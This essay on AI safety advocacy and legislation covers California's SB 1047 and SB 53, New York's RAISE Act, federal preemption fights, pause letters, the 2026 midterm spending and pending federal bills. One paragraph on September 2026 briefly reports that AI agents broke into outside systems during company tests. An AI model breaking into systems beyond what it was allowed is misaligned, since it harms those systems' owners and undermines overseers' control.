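Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, learned about the subject at local salons where researchers, founders and activists discussed the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, credits three co-sponsors with many of the bill's details and much of its support: the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic policy. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps write and promote a bill. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023, though the centre lobbied through a separate action fund.

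SB 1047 mainly concerned companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that these companies would have had to write, publish and follow a safety plan. They would also have needed outside auditors and a way to shut the model down.

SB 1047's chances looked good for most of 2024. The California Senate passed it 32–1 in May, according to California Compute, and the Assembly passed it 41–9 in August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes roughly one in six of the bills that reach him. But the Senate voted before most of the opposition had organised. Over the summer OpenAI, Google, Meta, several large investors and Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto. The Chamber argued that the bill would have "stifled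 AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and ignored smaller ones in risky settings. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). That can't have been his whole reason, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also covers only the largest models. The two bills differed more in what they required companies to do.

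| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
| New state regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Highest penalty | For a first violation that caused harm, 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |
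| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's sponsors kept making concessions until the last weeks. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and risk assessments of models that companies use only internally became confidential. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 guarded support, endorsed SB 53. Several leading companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so for them the law mainly made that promise enforceable.

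The vetoed bill, SB 1047, deserves some credit for the law that followed, SB 53. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a panel of experts to advise the state on AI risk, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The panel's June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which became the core of SB 53. Because Newsom announced the panel as his answer to the bill, the evidence that the bill mattered is much stronger than a resemblance between what campaigners wanted and what they got. It is less certain how much the sponsors' money mattered, since Wiener was a determined legislator who might have introduced something without them.

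After the veto, the sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) promised in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to keep working on legislation. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought the bill had exposed divisions among AI experts and that supporters could tailor their next attempt to those divisions. Supporters did so within a year, while the marriage campaigners took three years to try again in Maine.

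### New York follows California down

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State Assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer, co-wrote it. The bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul asked legislators to rewrite New York's RAISE Act, and the news site Transformer reported that she was trying to turn it "into an SB 53". She signed it that month after legislators agreed to amendments. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a small oversight office.

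Each state that legalized same-sex marriage gave couples the same right, so early wins did not give later states a weaker version to copy. California's AI compromise did, and it also gave the next state's governor an argument for consistency. A funder who backs a modest first law should expect other states to treat it as a ceiling, at least for a while.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

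In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption. The moratorium looked likely to succeed because the president wanted the bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

AI safety groups had campaigned against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, but so had 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety organisations and the music industry. With that many opponents, no single funder could claim much of the credit. The groups were also defending existing policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues found much easier than changing it. Funders' money may have mattered more in bringing opponents together early, but nobody has published evidence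 of that.

The defenders of state AI laws then faced several more attempts at preemption. Republican leaders tried and failed to put it into the annual defence bill late in 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected 2026 to begin with "one last preemption push", and in March the White House published a national framework that centred on preemption, according to CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash*.

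In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

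Repeated attempts favour the side that needs to win only once. If four independent attempts each have a 15 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 48 percent (1 − 0.85^4). A donor who funds one successful defence and then leaves may gain only a few months. But the campaigners who held on have made a lasting gain, since none of the three main bills before Congress in December 2026 overrides stronger state laws.

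### Calls for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory stopped. The institute was well funded. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021.

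In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work. The statement called for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, but no government adopted the ban. The institute has since helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations.

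In September 2026, some of what these open letters asked for happened. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Dario Amodei then called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence, which began with accidents and a resignation. The open letters may have made the idea of slowing down more familiar, though that would be hard to detect. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone needed a campaign to persuade them.

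Four customers also sued the companies over the pledges, alleging that a coordinated slowdown breaks antitrust law. Letters cannot resolve this, but Congress could by authorising a slowdown, so campaigners for a pause still need a law.

### Changes that nobody campaigned for

The toughest government action against an AI company so far had no philanthropic campaign behind it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may sell abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. Later OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had described its framework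 as voluntary.

If a foundation had given $10 million in the spring of 2026 to a campaign for federal licensing of advanced AI, its staff could have written a convincing report in mid-June saying that they had funded the idea, met the officials, and seen the government act within months. Every claim would have been true, but the grant would have had nothing to do with the government's decision. AI funders should remember this when grantees describe other wins, because governments are now making many decisions about AI for their own reasons.

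In another example, the September incidents led the leaders of six companies to sign an accord with Trump on 29 September. It promised internal controls, independent outside auditors and a committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

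Philanthropy probably contributed here, as it had before the Nunn–Lugar Act. Safety researchers had argued for outside audits for years, and donors had funded some of the few organisations able to carry them out, so the idea and the experts were available when officials wanted them. But the accord's resemblance to the advocates' proposals is weak evidence of their influence, since a government that dislikes regulation would also choose independent auditors.

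### The 2026 midterms

AI money entered congressional elections in August 2025, when investors and an OpenAI executive launched Leading the Future with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network wanted light regulation and one national set of rules, and that it set out to punish state lawmakers who had written their own AI rules.

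Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and asked for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave much more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, drew on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors and focused on defeating industry-friendly candidates.

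The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June, where Bores ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the race took 42 percent of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

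The industry defeated an author of the RAISE Act, but the seat still went to someone who wants safeguards. The safety side outspent its opponents by almost two to one and lost, so it should not count on money to protect the next legislator who writes a bill. Wiener won Pelosi's old seat in November, although bettors had given him a 44 percent chance of winning his primary, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

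After June, the industry became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Gage lists how the main groups did.

| Group | Results in November |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three contested races it entered; won safe seats |
| Public First | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
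| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | All their targets lost |

Public First's results are the most useful for judging the effect of money, because it backed candidates of both parties with the same message. The Republicans it backed did far worse than the Democrats, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. If its money had been decisive, the two groups should have done about equally well. Party explains nearly all of the difference, and what is left is too small a sample to show that money had an effect.

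Gage gives the same warning about the two groups that went "11 for 11" against their targets. Both opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 results concern ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, is a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles, and a Democratic wave can't explain his loss.

Spending may also work by frightening legislators, even when it doesn't change votes. White argues that the crypto industry's super PACs got much of their power this way. They now look less dangerous, because the industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate and he won anyway. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to fear AI money less as well. That is plausible, although Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

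Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes part of their victory to anxiety about AI. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Even if Chow is right, the anger existed before the advertisements, and little of it came from donors' spending.

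### Three bills, none of them law

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and will have three serious AI proposals to consider. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
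|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, with one Republican co-author |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government must approve the model | Model must meet government standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Government may set them |
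| Stage in early December | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

MONITOR would write into law roughly what the Trump administration already does by request and threat. SAFE is the strongest of the three and the first that would let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. No bill has come closer to what signers of the pause letters wanted. It would also make developers liable when a model does unintended harm to outsiders. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after signing, or in September 2028 if Trump signed it in March 2027.

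Hashim predicted after the election that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in early 2027. He expected as many as 56 Democratic senators, who would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He knows the bills well, but he also has a point of view. He edits Transformer, which belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the center as close to the AI safety movement.

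Baumgartner and colleagues' figures are less encouraging, because significant change was rare where the administration defended existing policy. Trump said in September that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators, so 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans, rather than the four needed to reach 60 votes. But Trump has already blocked models and signed an accord on audits, so he doesn't always defend existing policy, and a large change in Congress should also raise the estimate. A chance of between one in five and one in three for a binding federal law by the end of 2028 seems reasonable. Hashim's forecast is more specific and can be checked by next summer.

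Democrats may also fail to agree. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party won with many different kinds of candidate and little consensus on AI. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party cannot wait until 2028. Before the election, Leicht had similarly advised campaigners to prepare for the period just after the midterms and finish before the presidential primaries end that opportunity.

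### How AI compares with the earlier causes

| Cause | Time to a major win | Organised opposition | Public opinion at the start | How easily a win is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage equality | 14 years from the Haas grant to the national ruling | Well funded in 2008, outspent by 2012 | 35 percent in favour | Very hard after a constitutional ruling |
| Securing Soviet weapons | 8 years from Carnegie's programme to the act | Reluctant senators, no rich industry | Little public involvement | Hard, since destroyed warheads stay destroyed |
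| Climate law | 15 years from *Design to Win* to the 2022 act | Energy companies and the Tea Party | Few understood the 2009 bill | Congress cut much of it within three years |
| AI safety | 2½ years from the pause letter to SB 53 | About $100 million within a year of SB 1047's veto | 26 percent positive about AI, 46 percent negative | Easily, for executive measures; by Congress, for state laws |

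Public opinion is the largest difference. The marriage funders needed years of research to learn how to change minds, while AI campaigners began with a public that already distrusted the technology. In the poll CFR cites, only one American in ten was more excited than concerned about AI. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the senator and the former Trump adviser are now on the same side. Another large persuasion campaign would therefore add little.

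But many of these voters are angry about electricity bills, jobs and nearby data centres. A senator can satisfy them by restricting construction without ever voting on audits of advanced models. Health reform had organisers who could turn broad sympathy into pressure for one particular bill, and AI safety has much less of that capacity. The large majority against data centres makes this older lesson about organising more urgent.

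AI is changing too fast for funders to wait as long as the tobacco and marriage funders did, so a grant meant to influence bills in 2027 should go to experienced lawyers, engineers and former officials rather than to students. The practice of returning with a different bill after a defeat also suits AI policy, and it worked within a single year in the case of SB 53.

The marriage campaign's state-by-state plan only partly carries over to AI policy. States do test ideas. In September 2026, for example, California passed SB 813, which sets up a way to certify independent evaluators of AI, and the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on such evaluators. But one sentence in a federal bill could cancel every state AI law, so funders of state campaigns also need to fund some defence in Washington.

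Tobacco companies fought nearly every restriction, but AI companies have supported some rules and opposed others, sometimes within the same year. That gives campaigners allies, including a large donor with a stake in the rules. USCAP's experience with its business partners is a reason to be careful with such allies.

AI policy wins are unusually easy to reverse. The June order against Anthropic lasted 19 days, and a future president could drop the September accord without anyone's approval. Even a federal statute would have fewer natural defenders than the health law, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that an audit prevented. The best hope for a constituency may be the auditors, who will have a clear reason to defend the statute if it creates a few hundred firms and several thousand jobs testing AI systems.
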